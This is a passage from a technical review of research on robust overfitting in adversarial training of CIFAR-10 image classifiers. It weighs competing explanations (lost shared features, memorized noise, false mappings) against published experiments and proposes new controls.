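A low CAS could also result from a network's vulnerability instead of causing it. Wei and colleagues compute CAS from attacked images, and a successful attack changes the features that the network detects. For example, an attack that makes the network classify a car as a truck may weaken the evidence for "car" so much that the vector for cars no longer resembles the one for trucks. The CAS of only 2.1 after catastrophic overfitting, when robust accuracy dropped to nearly zero, is consistent with this. But the final networks in the table withstood more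 attacks than those at epoch 10 and still had lower scores, so successful attacks can't be the whole explanation. Computing CAS from clean images at the same checkpoints would remove the problem.

The researchers used clean images for ordinarily trained networks. The CAS of these networks was well below that of adversarially trained networks and changed little late in training. A network can therefore classify clean images well without much feature overlap between classes, which would explain why losing shared features need not reduce clean accuracy.

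The result also depends on how one compares the images. When Wei and colleagues compared every image in one class with every image in another, instead of comparing class averages, the average similarity stayed near zero throughout training. The decline reappeared when they matched each image only with the most similar one in the other class.

Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that contribute most to a prediction, illustrate this account. In one attacked picture of a car, the best checkpoint used the whole vehicle, including the wheels, while the final checkpoint relied mostly on the roof. For a horse, the final checkpoint relied mostly on the mane. But the researchers chose these pictures from those that only the best checkpoint classified correctly under attack, and they acknowledge that not every picture has features this easy to interpret.

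*AGAIN* (2023) describes a more direct intervention, a training method that finds the image regions that support the correct label and those that support a wrong one, then makes the network use a mixture of both. Regions that support a wrong label probably contain shared features. The method improved accuracy on clean and adversarial images, but it also mixes the statistics of different features, so using wider regions may not explain all of the improvement.

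### A model with three classes

Wei and colleagues analysed a model with three classes to show why training might discard useful features. Each class has one feature of its own, and each pair of classes shares another. A feature's value is normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma<\sqrt{\pi}\,\mu$ in images that have the feature, and is exactly zero in images that lack it. The attacker can change each value by up to $\varepsilon<\mu/2$.

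The classifier is linear, with the same weight $w_1\ge0$ for all class-specific features and $w_2\ge0$ for all shared ones. Training minimizes the score of the strongest wrong class minus that of the correct class, averaged over attacked images, plus a penalty on large weights. The objective simplifies to

$$-(\mu-2\varepsilon)\,w_1-\left(\mu-2\varepsilon-\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}}\right)w_2+\frac{\lambda}{2}\left(w_1^2+w_2^2\right).$$

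The extra term $\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$ makes shared features less attractive. An image has two of them, one in common with each wrong class, and the larger one helps the stronger rival. Training therefore sets $w_2$ to zero once ε exceeds

$$\varepsilon_0=\frac12\left(\mu-\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}}\right),$$

while $w_1$ stays positive. Soft labels raise this threshold. A second theorem states that increasing $w_2$ up to $w_1$ makes the correct class more likely to outscore any given wrong class under attack. Taken together, the two theorems seem to show that training discards features that would have helped.

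But the proof compares the correct class with only one wrong class, and an image is classified correctly only if the correct class outscores both. With $\mu=1$ and $\sigma=0.5$, the threshold $\varepsilon_0$ is about 0.36. At $\varepsilon=0.4$, training sets $w_2$ to zero, and the classifier labels 65.5 per cent of attacked images correctly. If both kinds of feature had equal weight, the correct class would outscore a given rival 71.4 per cent of the time, but it would outscore both only 57.4 per cent of the time. At every $\varepsilon$ above the threshold, shared features in this model are, on average, evidence for the stronger rival, so giving them a small weight results in lower accuracy than giving them none.

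The model also has no epochs and no limit on the amount of data, so it can't represent overfitting. In it, shared features are more sensitive to attacks than class-specific features of the same strength. The claim that losing the shared features makes a network less robust depends on the experiments.

### Memorization without forgetting

A network can also overfit while keeping everything useful that it has learned. Li and Li (2025), in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, set out to explain how a network can classify clean test images and attacked training images correctly but fail on attacked test images. They start with an ordinary classifier $f_{clean}$ that is accurate but easy to attack, and add an exception around each training image $x_i$:

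$$f(x)=\begin{cases} y_i & \text{if } \lVert x-x_i\rVert\le\varepsilon \text{ for some training image } x_i,\\ f_{clean}(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

No attack works on the training images. New images almost always lie outside the exceptions, and there the classifier is as accurate on clean images and as vulnerable to attack as it was before. The construction requires images of different classes to be more than $2\varepsilon$ apart so that the exceptions don't conflict.

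Li and Li proved that a network needs only about $N\cdot D$ extra parameters to add these exceptions, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $N$ is the number of training images and $D$ the number of input values. A classifier that is robust on new images can require a number of parameters that grows exponentially with $D$. Memorization can therefore take far fewer parameters than learning a robust rule. Exponential growth is the worst case, though, and CIFAR-10 networks become partly robust on new images before they overfit.

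To study what training actually learns, Li and Li used a simpler kind of data. Each input has several patches. One contains a signal of strength α, such as a cat's whiskers, pointing in opposite directions for the two classes, and the others contain random noise. The training attack can only change the signal. For a small convolutional network, the score for the correct class is proportional to

$$s^q\,U+V.$$

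$U$ measures how well the network has learned the signal, $s$ is the strength of the signal left after any attack, and $V$ measures how far the network has memorized the noise in that input. The exponent $q$ depends on the network's activation function and is an odd number, such as 3.

Training has three phases. First, $U$ grows until the network classifies clean inputs correctly. Second, the growth of $U$ almost stops, because an attack can still remove nearly all of the signal and a larger $U$ does little for attacked inputs. If the attack leaves a tenth of the signal and $q=3$, the signal contributes only a thousandth of what it did before. Third, $V$ grows for every training input until the memorized noise is enough to classify that input correctly under attack. This memorization doesn't help with a new input, which has different noise. The network classifies a new input correctly when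 it is clean, because the signal is intact, but may do no better than guessing under attack.

In this model, the perturbation is a feature of the target class because weakening one class's signal moves the input towards the other class. But $U$ stays positive, so the network never associates that feature with the wrong label. A perturbation can therefore contain target-class features and cause robust overfitting without producing a false mapping.

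Li and Li tested the theory on artificial data with 20 training examples. The network classified all of them correctly under attack. On new examples, its accuracy was 98.5 per cent without an attack and 17.5 per cent with one. However, the attack was exactly as large as the signal, so it could erase the signal, and no classifier could have done better than guessing on new examples under attack. The theorem assumes an attack slightly smaller than the signal, so a robust classifier exists. It describes how training ends but doesn't show that robust test accuracy was higher earlier, so it explains a gap between training and test accuracy better than it explains a decline in test accuracy.

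### Images that a network can't learn robustly

In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026), Lee and Chung build on this model but attribute the memorization to a small group of training images. To find these images, they trained 60 networks of each architecture on CIFAR-10, using six training methods and ten random seeds, and attacked the training images at each network's best checkpoint. They call an image robustly unlearnable if all 60 networks misclassified it.

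Of the 50,000 training images, 8,979 were unlearnable for MobileNet-V2, 5,217 for ResNet-18 and only 1,559 for the much larger WideResNet-34-10. The number also rises with ε. For ResNet-18, it was 38 at 2/255, 642 at 4/255, 2,518 at 6/255 and 7,865 at 10/255. Most of these images are therefore too hard only for a particular network under a particular attack.

In Lee and Chung's model, robust test error approaches zero if the network can learn the signal in every training image. Adding even a few unlearnable images, which the network can fit only by memorizing their noise, raises the error to at least about one half, even on new images of the learnable kind. The network still learns the signal in the learnable images, but an attacker can override that signal by adding a memorized noise pattern.

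In Li and Li's model, memorized noise fails to protect new images, and in Lee and Chung's model it also gives the attacker a new weakness to exploit. But in Lee and Chung's model only the test attack can change the noise patches, so the network never has to defend this weakness during training. In real adversarial training, the attack can change every pixel, which may discourage this kind of memorization.

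Their experiments with photographs don't share this limitation. When the researchers replaced up to 20 per cent of the learnable CIFAR-10 images in a training set with unlearnable ones, a ResNet-18 overfitted more as the share of unlearnable images increased. Because they changed the training set deliberately, this is more than a correlation. Shuffling the labels of the unlearnable images had made no difference to the decline, but shuffling those of an equal number of learnable images seriously reduced test accuracy. The network therefore learns something general from the learnable images.

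Lee and Chung also used the model to explain why a more robust teacher can produce a less robust student in distillation. They compared two teachers across five distillation methods. The more robust teacher withstood AutoAttack on 66.10 per cent of test images but was confident about the images its students couldn't learn. Its students' robust accuracy fell by an average of 7.23 percentage points between the best and final checkpoints. The other teacher withstood AutoAttack on 57.71 per cent of test images but was uncertain about the images its students couldn't learn, and their robust accuracy fell by an average of 0.53 points. Lee and Chung's explanation is that the teacher's uncertainty about these images makes its students less likely to memorize them.

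A network can also teach a new network of the same architecture. When Lee and Chung used a ResNet-18 as the teacher, the student overfitted less with the teacher's best checkpoint and more with its final one. Both teachers had the same architecture, so architecture can't explain the difference between their students.

### Images that lose their robustness

Lee and Chung then looked at which test images lose robustness. They attacked a ResNet-18 with 20-step PGD at its best and final checkpoints and grouped the images by the result. The table gives the percentage of test images in each group, averaged over ten runs.

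| Correct under attack | Standard adversarial training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| At both checkpoints | 34.36 | 40.24 |
| Only at the best checkpoint | 10.21 | 7.32 |
| Only at the final checkpoint | 3.30 | 3.72 |
| At neither checkpoint | 52.13 | 48.72 |

Under standard adversarial training, the final network misclassified almost a quarter of the attacked images that the best checkpoint had classified correctly, and correctly classified a smaller number that the best checkpoint had got wrong. Without an attack, it still classified more than 95 per cent of the newly misclassified images correctly. Accuracy on these images necessarily fell to almost zero as the attack grew to 8/255, because the researchers had selected images that the final network got wrong at that strength.

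Lee and Chung conclude that the network keeps the features it needs to recognize these images, but that memorized noise distorts its decision boundary and makes the images easier to attack. The high clean accuracy shows that the network can still recognize dogs and cars, but it is also compatible with a loss of features. The best checkpoint recognized all these images even under attack, so most of them are probably easy to classify when clean. A network that had stopped using wheels could still recognize a clear picture of a car by its roof, then fail when an attack hid the roof.

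### Losing features or adding noise

CAS doesn't settle the question either, because cosine similarity depends on every component of the two vectors. Suppose cars and trucks start with the vectors $(1,1,0)$ and $(1,0,1)$, where the first number is the contribution of wheels. Their similarity is 0.5. If the network keeps all three features and adds a class-specific detail of strength 2 for each class, the vectors become $(1,1,0,2,0)$ and $(1,0,1,0,2)$, and the similarity drops to 0.17 even though wheels contribute as much as before.

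Averaging over many test images should partly cancel out details that the network memorized from single training images, so they would probably affect CAS less than this. But an attack may bring out the same memorized pattern in many images of a class. Reporting the size of each shared contribution, as well as the similarity, would show whether wheels count for less.

Even a smaller contribution would be ambiguous, since each term in the attribution vector is a feature multiplied by its weight. The network may no longer detect wheels reliably under attack, or it may still detect them but give them less weight. To tell these apart, one could freeze the final network's internal representation and retrain only its last layer on attacked images that the network hasn't seen. If robust accuracy returned to its earlier peak, the useful features would still be there. If it didn't, the network might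 have lost them, or memorized noise might have made the whole representation easier to attack.

The best evidence about causes comes from replacing learnable images with unlearnable ones and from exchanging teachers. These experiments show that pressure to fit certain images makes overfitting worse, but not what the network changes to fit them. It could memorize noise in a car that looks like a truck, or it could stop using the wheels, which make the two hard to tell apart. A teacher that is uncertain about such a car would relieve the pressure in both cases. The dependence on ε up to 8/255 doesn't distinguish these explanations either, because unlearnable images become more common and the fall in CAS grows over the same range.

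Measuring CAS in the replacement experiment could distinguish between the accounts. If CAS fell just as far in a network trained only on learnable images, while robust accuracy held steady, losing shared features could hardly cause robust overfitting. If CAS fell only when the training set contained unlearnable images, losing shared features might be part of how the network fits those images.

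## Do attacks on overfitted models still carry target-class features?

If an overfitted network has linked cat patterns with the label "dog", an attacker can make it call a new picture of a cat "dog" by making the picture more cat-like. The perturbation then contains no features of dogs, the target class. Memorized labels or lost features could also make a network easy to fool, but neither would lead us to expect perturbations without target-class features. Examining what attacks on overfitted networks contain is therefore the most direct test of false mappings, and Wang and colleagues did this in two experiments. Target-class features seem to fade as overfitting grows in one experiment, but in the other they seem about as useful late in training as they were before overfitting began.

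### An early checkpoint as judge

The first experiment uses two checkpoints from the same training run, one from epoch 60, before robust overfitting starts, and one from a later epoch. Wang and colleagues use ten PGD steps at ε = 8/255 to perturb the test images against the later checkpoint, and keep those it misclassifies. They then give these images to the epoch-60 checkpoint and count how often it chooses the same wrong class.

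Suppose the later checkpoint classifies an attacked cat image as a dog. If the epoch-60 checkpoint does too, the perturbation probably contains something the network relied on to recognize dogs before it overfitted. If the epoch-60 checkpoint still classifies the image as a cat, the attack must have worked mainly through something the network learned later.

Agreement kept falling after the learning-rate decay as robust overfitting got worse. It also fell under the cosine and linear schedules, so the effect doesn't depend on an abrupt cut in the learning rate. Wang and colleagues repeated the check with ReBAT, their training method for preventing robust overfitting. ReBAT cuts the learning rate by much less and keeps the network's predictions close to those of a running average of its past parameters. Attacks on ReBAT networks still needed many target-class features to succeed. Wang and colleagues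 take the fall in agreement under standard adversarial training as proof that false mappings give attackers shortcuts.

If an attack uses a false mapping, an early checkpoint should agree less often on the wrong class and also become more confident in the correct one. In the made-up example of a false mapping, the attacker raised a cat's faint pattern from 0.5 to 2.5, and the overfitted network classified the image as "dog". In the network from before the decay, the same change would have raised the score for "cat" from 2.5 to 4.5. Wang and colleagues count only agreement on the wrong class, so their result doesn't show whether the attacked cats became more cat-like or merely failed to become dog-like.

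### Relearning from epochs 60 and 1,000

In the second experiment, Wang and colleagues ran the relearning test on attacked training images from epoch 60 and epoch 1,000. At the usual attack strength, the network at epoch 1,000 misclassified fewer than 2,700 of the 50,000 training images, too few for further training. They therefore used 20 PGD steps and doubled ε to 16/255. This attack succeeded on 78.38 per cent of the images at epoch 60 and 34.86 per cent at epoch 1,000.

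They took the same number of successful examples from each checkpoint and labelled each example with the wrong class the network had chosen. They continued training each checkpoint on its own examples for 20 epochs at a learning rate of 0.1 and then 10 at 0.01. Like the checkpoint from epoch 60, the one from epoch 1,000 passed 55 per cent clean accuracy, and random labels again reduced accuracy to about 10 per cent.

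Wang and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples made during adversarial training contain non-robust features of the class the network predicted. This conclusion fits their account at epoch 60 but fits it less well at epoch 1,000, because by then the network has been overfitting for hundreds of epochs.

### Attack size, or training against test images

Attack size could explain the difference between the two experiments. PGD continues after it has succeeded, so a 16/255 attack can add real features of the target class even where a shortcut would have been enough. Crawford and colleagues' ensemble measure gives some support for this. Among successful attacks on their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the share that hardly affected other networks was smaller at 16/255 than at 8/255.

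Another possible explanation is the choice of images, and it fits the false-mapping account well. By epoch 1,000, the network resists almost every attack within 8/255 on its training images, so it must also resist attacks that make training cats more cat-like. Those attacks would still work on new cats. An attacker would need a larger perturbation, and perhaps real dog features, to make the network classify a training cat as a dog. Target-class features would then disappear from attacks on test images but remain in attacks on training images.

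The two experiments differ in both attack size and choice of images, so they can't separate these explanations. Running the epoch-60 check on training and test images at both 8/255 and 16/255 would be a simple way to separate them. About 2,700 attacks on training images succeed at 8/255, which is too few for relearning but plenty for this check. If attack size matters, agreement should be higher at 16/255 for both kinds of image. If the choice of images matters, agreement should remain high for training images even at 8/255. If agreement fell as much for training images as for test images, shortcuts would be a less convincing explanation.

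The results may not conflict, because they measure different things. A fall in agreement means that fewer attacks contain features the epoch-60 network recognizes, but many attacks could still contain them. A network can learn what dogs look like even if only some of the perturbations in its training set contain dog features. The relearning experiment suggests that enough of these features remain at epoch 1,000 for a network to learn from, but it can't show that there are as many as before.

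### Other reasons for falling agreement

We should expect some fall in agreement even if the network learns nothing false. If the attacked checkpoint were also from epoch 60, agreement would be 100 per cent, because the same network would be classifying the same images twice. As training changes the network, its weaknesses will probably change too, which would lower agreement.

A run without learning-rate decay would show how much ordinary drift lowers agreement. Wang and colleagues use such a run in their other tests of false mappings but don't describe one for this test. Even that control might not be enough, because the decay itself can change how well attacks transfer.

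In *Going Further*, Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon (2023) measured this change in ordinary training, where the network sees no adversarial perturbations and so can't learn false mappings from them. They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs and divided the learning rate by ten at epochs 50 and 100. At every epoch they attacked the network and tested the adversarial examples on ten independently trained networks. For all ten, transfer peaked between epochs 51 and 55, just after the first cut, and later declined. When they made a single cut at a different epoch, the peak moved with it. With a constant learning rate, transfer levelled off without a peak.

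Agreement can therefore fall after the learning rate decays even without robust overfitting, and a run at a constant learning rate would not reveal this. An ordinarily trained network with the same schedule would be a useful second control. Gubri and colleagues used independent networks as judges, so a network's drift from its earlier state can't explain their result. Attacks on the later network seem to depend more on weaknesses specific to it. If the same happens in adversarial training, falling agreement could mean that attacks exploit more adversarial bugs, without any false mapping.

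Gubri and colleagues link transfer to the sharpness of the training loss, or how quickly the loss rises when the parameters change. Sharpness dropped at each cut in the learning rate and then slowly increased, while transfer peaked and then declined. Training methods that penalize sharpness produced networks whose adversarial examples transferred better. This complicates the comparison with ReBAT, which is also designed to flatten the loss. Attacks on a ReBAT network might transfer better to any judge, including the epoch-60 checkpoint, simply because the network's loss is flatter. ReBAT's smaller learning-rate cuts may also keep the network closer to how it was earlier in training.

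The epoch-60 checkpoint can also miss real features, because it detects only those it uses. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* reports that an overfitting network comes to rely less on features that several classes share. If so, an attack on a late checkpoint might add the outline of a car's roof to a truck. The late checkpoint may then classify the image as a car, while an earlier one that also relies on other parts of the vehicle may not. The check would then miss a real car feature in the perturbation.

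Attacks may also stop before reaching the target class when a network is easy to fool. Tian and Mao (2023), in *On robust overfitting*, found that the average distance PGD moved CIFAR-10 test images fell during adversarial training, although the maximum allowed distance stayed the same. A shorter perturbation can contain dog features and still be too weak to move the image across the epoch-60 network's decision boundary. Recording the changes in that network's probabilities, as well as its final prediction, would reveal such cases.

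### Limits of the relearning test

The relearning result at epoch 1,000 has the same main weakness as the one at epoch 60. Training starts from the network that supplied the labels, so random labels are a poor comparison. The 55 per cent accuracy is also less impressive given the starting accuracy. At epoch 200, the same kind of network classified 84.67 per cent of clean test images correctly. If its accuracy was similar at epoch 1,000, relearning lowered it substantially. The final figure could largely reflect earlier knowledge that survived the training on wrong labels. The high learning rate of 0.1 makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

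Wang and colleagues also discuss the problem that an untargeted attack doesn't choose its labels at random. Attacked pictures of dogs may often be labeled "cat", so the new label is related to the visible animal. They argue that this can only make relearning harder, because a network that links visible dogs with "cat" will misclassify clean dogs. That is true for typical dogs, but attacks succeed most easily on pictures that already look somewhat like another class, and the network may learn something about cats from a dog that resembles one, even without a perturbation. Training on the unperturbed pictures with the same wrong labels would measure this effect.

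The larger ε matters here too, because it could have let the attack add features that count as robust at the usual limit. The resulting accuracy would then be weak evidence about the non-robust features that the false-mapping account depends on.

Ilyas and colleagues avoided the problem of the starting network by training new classifiers from scratch. They also built a shifted dataset with perturbations from a robust model. A classifier trained on this dataset gave clean test images the correct label only 5.8 per cent of the time and the shifted label 65.5 per cent of the time, so it had mostly learned to match visible objects with wrong labels.

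This result doesn't directly contradict Wang and colleagues, because the visible object perfectly predicts the wrong label in a shifted dataset but didn't in their untargeted attacks. Ilyas and colleagues also didn't compare a robust model before and after overfitting. But the 5.8 per cent shows that relearning from an adversarially trained network can fail when the new classifier starts from scratch. The figures above 55 per cent may depend on starting from a network that could already classify clean images.

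A difference in relearning accuracy between checkpoints could also come from the shape of their decision boundaries. Yang, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models*, measured how gradually a network's answer changes between an image $x$ of class $i$ and an adversarial example $x'$ that the network puts in class $j$:

$$\Theta=\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert x-x'\rVert\int_0^1 \mathbf 1\{\alpha<f_i(x_s)-f_j(x_s)<\beta\}\,ds\right],\qquad x_s=s\,x+(1-s)\,x'.$$

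Here $f_i$ and $f_j$ are the network's probabilities for the two classes. With $\alpha=0$ and $\beta=0.75$, thickness is the average distance over which class $i$ leads class $j$ by less than 75 percentage points. In ordinary training, the boundary became thinner after each cut in the learning rate. Yang and colleagues made relabelled datasets with four ordinarily trained networks and found that datasets from networks with thicker boundaries gave lower relearning accuracy.

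If the same relation holds in adversarial training, the decay could raise relearning accuracy by thinning the boundary, while overfitting lowers accuracy by removing target-class features. These effects might partly cancel out, so the perturbations at epochs 60 and 1,000 could contain different numbers of useful features even if relearning accuracy is similar.

### Retraining on images from successive checkpoints

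Tian and Mao came closer to a clean relearning test. They perturbed all the training and test images at successive checkpoints of an adversarial training run. For each checkpoint, they trained a network from scratch on the perturbed training images, using ordinary training, and tested it on the perturbed test images. They kept the correct labels, unlike Ilyas and colleagues.

On CIFAR-10, the new networks' average test error rose from 3.6 per cent at checkpoint 80 to 23.89 per cent at checkpoint 120, just as robust overfitting set in. On CIFAR-100, it rose from 19 to 48.99 per cent. On MNIST, where the original network didn't overfit, the error stayed low. When the weight decay was changed on CIFAR-10, robust overfitting and the new networks' error rose or fell together.

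The early error of 3.6 per cent is surprisingly low. It is about the same as that of ordinary training on clean images, although these perturbations were made to fool a robust network. This may be because attacks early in training change each class in a consistent way. If they usually add cat features to dogs, a new network can learn that a visible dog with cat features is still a dog, and the perturbed test dogs will have those features too. This clue becomes less useful as the attacks become less consistent. The rise in error would then fit the fading of target-class features, but also a growing number of bugs.

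Tian and Mao attribute the rise to what they call local dispersion. They start the attack from two random points near the same image, $x+\rho$ and $x+\rho'$, and measure how far apart the resulting adversarial examples are:

$$\tilde\gamma_t(x,y)=\mathbb{E}_{\rho,\rho'}\left\lVert Q_t(x+\rho)-Q_t(x+\rho')\right\rVert_2^2.$$

$Q_t$ is the complete attack on checkpoint $t$. Dispersion increased during training even as the perturbations became shorter, because their directions spread out. Tian and Mao suggest that the decision boundary becomes more irregular as the network memorizes perturbed training images. Attacks that added the same dog features from every starting point should stay fairly close together, so the growing spread somewhat supports the idea that attacks on later checkpoints exploit many small, local weaknesses.

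They also derived an upper bound on the gap between a new network's training and test loss, and the bound grows with the square root of the average dispersion. But the term containing dispersion is at most twice as large as another term that stays fixed throughout training. The bound therefore can't account for a more than sixfold rise in error, although dispersion might still contribute to the rise.

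Tian and Mao treat the perturbed training and test images as independent samples from the same distribution, but the attacked network was trained on the training images. Once it overfits, it resists most attacks on those images but misclassifies many attacked test images, so the two sets may contain different kinds of perturbation. A new network trained on one set would then do worse on the other, even if the perturbed test images were no harder to learn from. Attacking only images that the original network was not trained on, and splitting those into new training and test sets, would remove this difference.

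### A more decisive experiment

No published study appears to have compared the best and final checkpoints with independent judges and with relearning from scratch. One experiment on CIFAR-10 could combine the two methods.

One would split the 50,000 training images into two halves and adversarially train a network on the first half, saving its best and final checkpoints. The best checkpoint is a better baseline than epoch 60 because it has usually already trained at the lower learning rate. One would then attack both checkpoints on the same test images, with the same target class for each image, and compare perturbations of equal Euclidean length. Otherwise, attacks on the final checkpoint could appear to contain fewer features only because they were shorter.

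The judges would be networks trained from other random seeds, four on the first half of the images and four on the second. Each would also have a best and a final checkpoint. The ensemble measure should use the judges' best checkpoints, because overfitted judges might all have learned the same false mappings, and an attack that exploited one of these mappings would count as using a real feature. The measure should also use the same judges for both attacked checkpoints.

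The Jensen–Shannon distance shows how much the probabilities change but not which classes gain, so the separate probabilities are also needed. Suppose that, for a clean picture of a cat, the judges give probabilities of 70 per cent to "cat", 20 to "dog" and 10 to everything else. If an attack makes the picture more cat-like and the figures become 85, 8 and 7, the distance is 0.14. If it adds dog features and they become 35, 55 and 10, the distance is 0.27. Judged by distance alone, an attack that strengthened the original class could look like a weaker version of one that added the target class.

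For relearning, one would perturb the second half of the training images to attack each checkpoint, since the attacked network has never seen them. Each attack would aim for a random class, and the image would be labelled with that class even if the attack failed. New networks would then train from scratch on each set, and their accuracy on clean test images would indicate how much information the set contained about the target classes. Random targets let some robust features leak, but this would affect both checkpoints, so the difference between their accuracies would be more informative than either accuracy alone.

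The table shows what each explanation predicts for attacks on the final checkpoint, compared with those on the best one.

| Explanation | Judges' best checkpoints | Final checkpoints of judges trained on the other half | Relearning from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| False mappings | More confident in the original class | Often fooled | Less accurate, mainly for classes that attacks often confused in training |
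| Memorized training images | Little change in either class | Seldom fooled | Less accurate |
| Loss of shared features | More confident in the target class | Often fooled | Still well above guessing |

The judges trained on the other half of the dataset matter because networks trained on different images would memorize different details. Dong, Xu and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to memorized one-hot labels on hard images, and those images would differ between the halves. A false mapping from cat patterns to "dog" should be much the same in networks trained on either half, because attacks push dogs towards "cat" in both. If attacks on an overfitted network fooled overfitted judges from the other half while making early-stopped judges more confident in the original class, the result would be hard to explain by memorization of individual images.

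The result might also vary by class pair, with attacks strengthening the original class only for pairs such as cats and dogs and exploiting memorized details for other pairs. Reporting the judges' probabilities for each pair would show this. The experiment should also include a run with a constant learning rate and an ordinarily trained network with the standard schedule, to measure how much the judges' probabilities change from drift and decay alone.

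None of this would need much computing power. Wang and colleagues report that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 takes about 132 seconds per epoch on one RTX 3090 graphics card. At that speed, training the attacked network and eight judges, each for 200 epochs on half the images, would take about 33 hours.

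## Is the cause in the perturbations, the images or the choice of training examples?

Much of the evidence on robust overfitting comes from inspecting networks that have already overfitted. Some researchers have instead changed one part of adversarial training and checked whether robust overfitting still occurred. Their conclusions seem to conflict. One group blames non-robust features in the training images, and another blames the natural images themselves. Some blame the examples a network already fits well, while others blame the ones that are hardest to fit.

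### Adding features to the training images

Wang and colleagues started from the checkpoint at epoch 100, just before the first cut in the learning rate. They gave every training image an extra perturbation of at most 4/255, computed like a PGD attack but with steps that lowered the loss instead of raising it. They then continued adversarial training on the altered images for ten epochs, with or without the cut. For comparison, they also trained on images with random noise of the same maximum size.

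With the cut, stronger added features lowered robust accuracy on the test images, but the drop was much smaller without it. Wang and colleagues conclude that memorizing non-robust features after the cut harms robustness.

But a perturbation that lowers the loss on a picture of a dog makes the picture more dog-like, so a network that links the added features with "dog" learns a correct association. False mappings require cat features in pictures labelled "dog", and this experiment adds none. The experiment fits the formal definition of a falsely memorized feature better, because that definition doesn't mention other classes. The strengthened dog pattern may withstand attacks on the altered training images, while an attacker can still reverse it in new images.

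The added features may also do harm simply by weakening the training attack. Take a classifier that adds up pixel values with weights $w$. A helpful perturbation of size $\eta$ raises the evidence for the correct class by $\eta\lVert w\rVert_1$, and the attack then lowers it by $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1$. Compared with the original picture, the evidence changes by

$$-(\varepsilon-\eta)\lVert w\rVert_1.$$

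With $\eta$ = 4/255 and ε = 8/255, the network trains against the equivalent of a 4/255 attack on the original images. If it is then tested against the full 8/255 attack on images without added features, its robust accuracy should drop even if it has memorized nothing. The noise control can't rule this out, because random noise raises some terms of the sum and lowers others, so their effects mostly cancel. If all 3,072 weights are equal in magnitude, uniform noise typically shifts the sum only 1/96 as far as a helpful perturbation of the same maximum size.

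The effect of the learning rate could have a similar explanation. Wang and colleagues added the features once and did not update them. A large learning rate soon changes the network, so features that suited the epoch-100 checkpoint may help the later network less. A small learning rate keeps the network close to that checkpoint, where the features still offset much of the attack.

A related experiment by Yu, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting from the Feature Generalization Perspective*, supports this reading. They also added perturbations in the opposite direction to the attack, but between epochs 50 and 100, before any cut in the learning rate. They tried sizes of 2, 4, 6 and 8/255, and robust test accuracy fell as the size increased. Random noise of the same size had no such effect. When they increased the perturbation gradually, the training and test curves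 resembled robust overfitting. The results were similar when they began at epoch 25 or 75.

The damage therefore doesn't depend on small training steps. At 8/255, the added perturbation can cancel the whole attack, which leaves something close to standard training. Networks trained the standard way have almost no robustness at that ε.

Stronger training attacks have the opposite effect. Wang and colleagues' network lost less robustness when they raised the training ε after the learning-rate cut. According to the balance account, this is because the network can't fit as many non-robust features. But this result and the harm from added features would both also follow if robustness at 8/255 depends mainly on the strength of the training attack.

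A better test of false mappings would add features of a chosen wrong class to training images, for example cat features to pictures of dogs, and keep the correct labels. If the model learns false mappings, attacks after the learning-rate cut should make it misclassify more cat test images as dogs, with no similar rise for pairs of classes that the researchers did not alter.

### Removing the perturbations but keeping the images

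Yu and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of the images from that of their perturbations. They trained a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the standard schedule, but from epoch 100 they treated training images differently if the images' loss under attack was below 1.7. The table shows what they did with these images.

| Run | Images with a loss below 1.7 | Robust overfitting |
|---|---|---|
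| Baseline | Kept, with perturbations | Severe |
| Perturbations removed | Kept, without perturbations | Severe |
| Images and perturbations removed | Dropped | Much milder |

The last two runs differ only in whether the unperturbed images stay in the training set. Yu and colleagues infer that robust overfitting stems from the natural data. They found the same pattern with a WideResNet-34-10, with TRADES and on CIFAR-100, where they used a threshold of 4.0.

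The inference is too strong, because perturbations remain in all three runs. Images with a loss above 1.7 still receive them, and on the false-mapping account these images matter most, since they include those on which the attack succeeds most clearly. The design also can't show what a perturbation does without its image. If robust overfitting needs both, removing the image will stop it even though the image isn't the sole cause.

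Clean images may also lower robustness by making training more like ordinary training. Once the network does moderately well on an attacked image, the second run replaces that image with its clean version, so a growing share of the training doesn't teach robustness. Test robustness could then fall even if the network isn't memorizing attacked images.

Another experiment in the same paper shows that the perturbations matter. Yu and colleagues kept the low-loss images but varied the strength of the attack on them from 0 to 24/255, while still testing at 8/255. Robust overfitting became milder as the attack got stronger, and almost disappeared above about 16/255. In the baseline, robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack fell from 52.28 per cent at the best checkpoint to 44.46 per cent at the end of training. With an attack of 14/255 on the low-loss images, it fell from 56.37 to 51.96 per cent.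 The natural images were the same in all these runs, so they can't be the whole explanation.

Yu and colleagues' full account involves both the perturbations and the images. They suggest that perturbations make the features in natural images generalize less well. Before overfitting starts, the network is already more robust on some training images than on test images. Where the network is less robust, the attack mainly disrupts non-robust features. Where it is more robust, the attack has to disrupt robust features to raise the loss. Similar content therefore receives different perturbations in training and test images, which harms what the network learns from it. Robustness on test images then falls, which widens the gap and makes the perturbations differ further.

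This account is more compatible with false mappings than the phrase "natural data" suggests. A dog may look somewhat like a cat without any attack, and a network that closely fits the image's label could link the cat-like pattern with "dog". The features of the other class would then come from the photograph instead of the perturbation. Ordinary training could create the same false link, but hardly anyone would notice because ordinary networks have little robustness to lose.

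The second run is some evidence against false mappings learned from perturbations as the cause. A loss of 1.7 means that the network gives the correct class a probability of $e^{-1.7}$, or about 18 per cent. In that run, the network stops training on the attacked version of an image as soon as the probability passes this level, so it has little opportunity to fit perturbed images closely. If the decline that followed was ordinary robust overfitting, then robust overfitting can occur without a close fit to perturbed images.

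### Removing examples by their current loss

The idea of sorting examples by their loss comes from an earlier paper by largely the same group, *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond* (Yu, Han and colleagues, 2022). They first compared training at several values of ε. Most training examples had a small loss under weak attacks, which cause little robust overfitting, while strong attacks produced a mixture of small and large losses.

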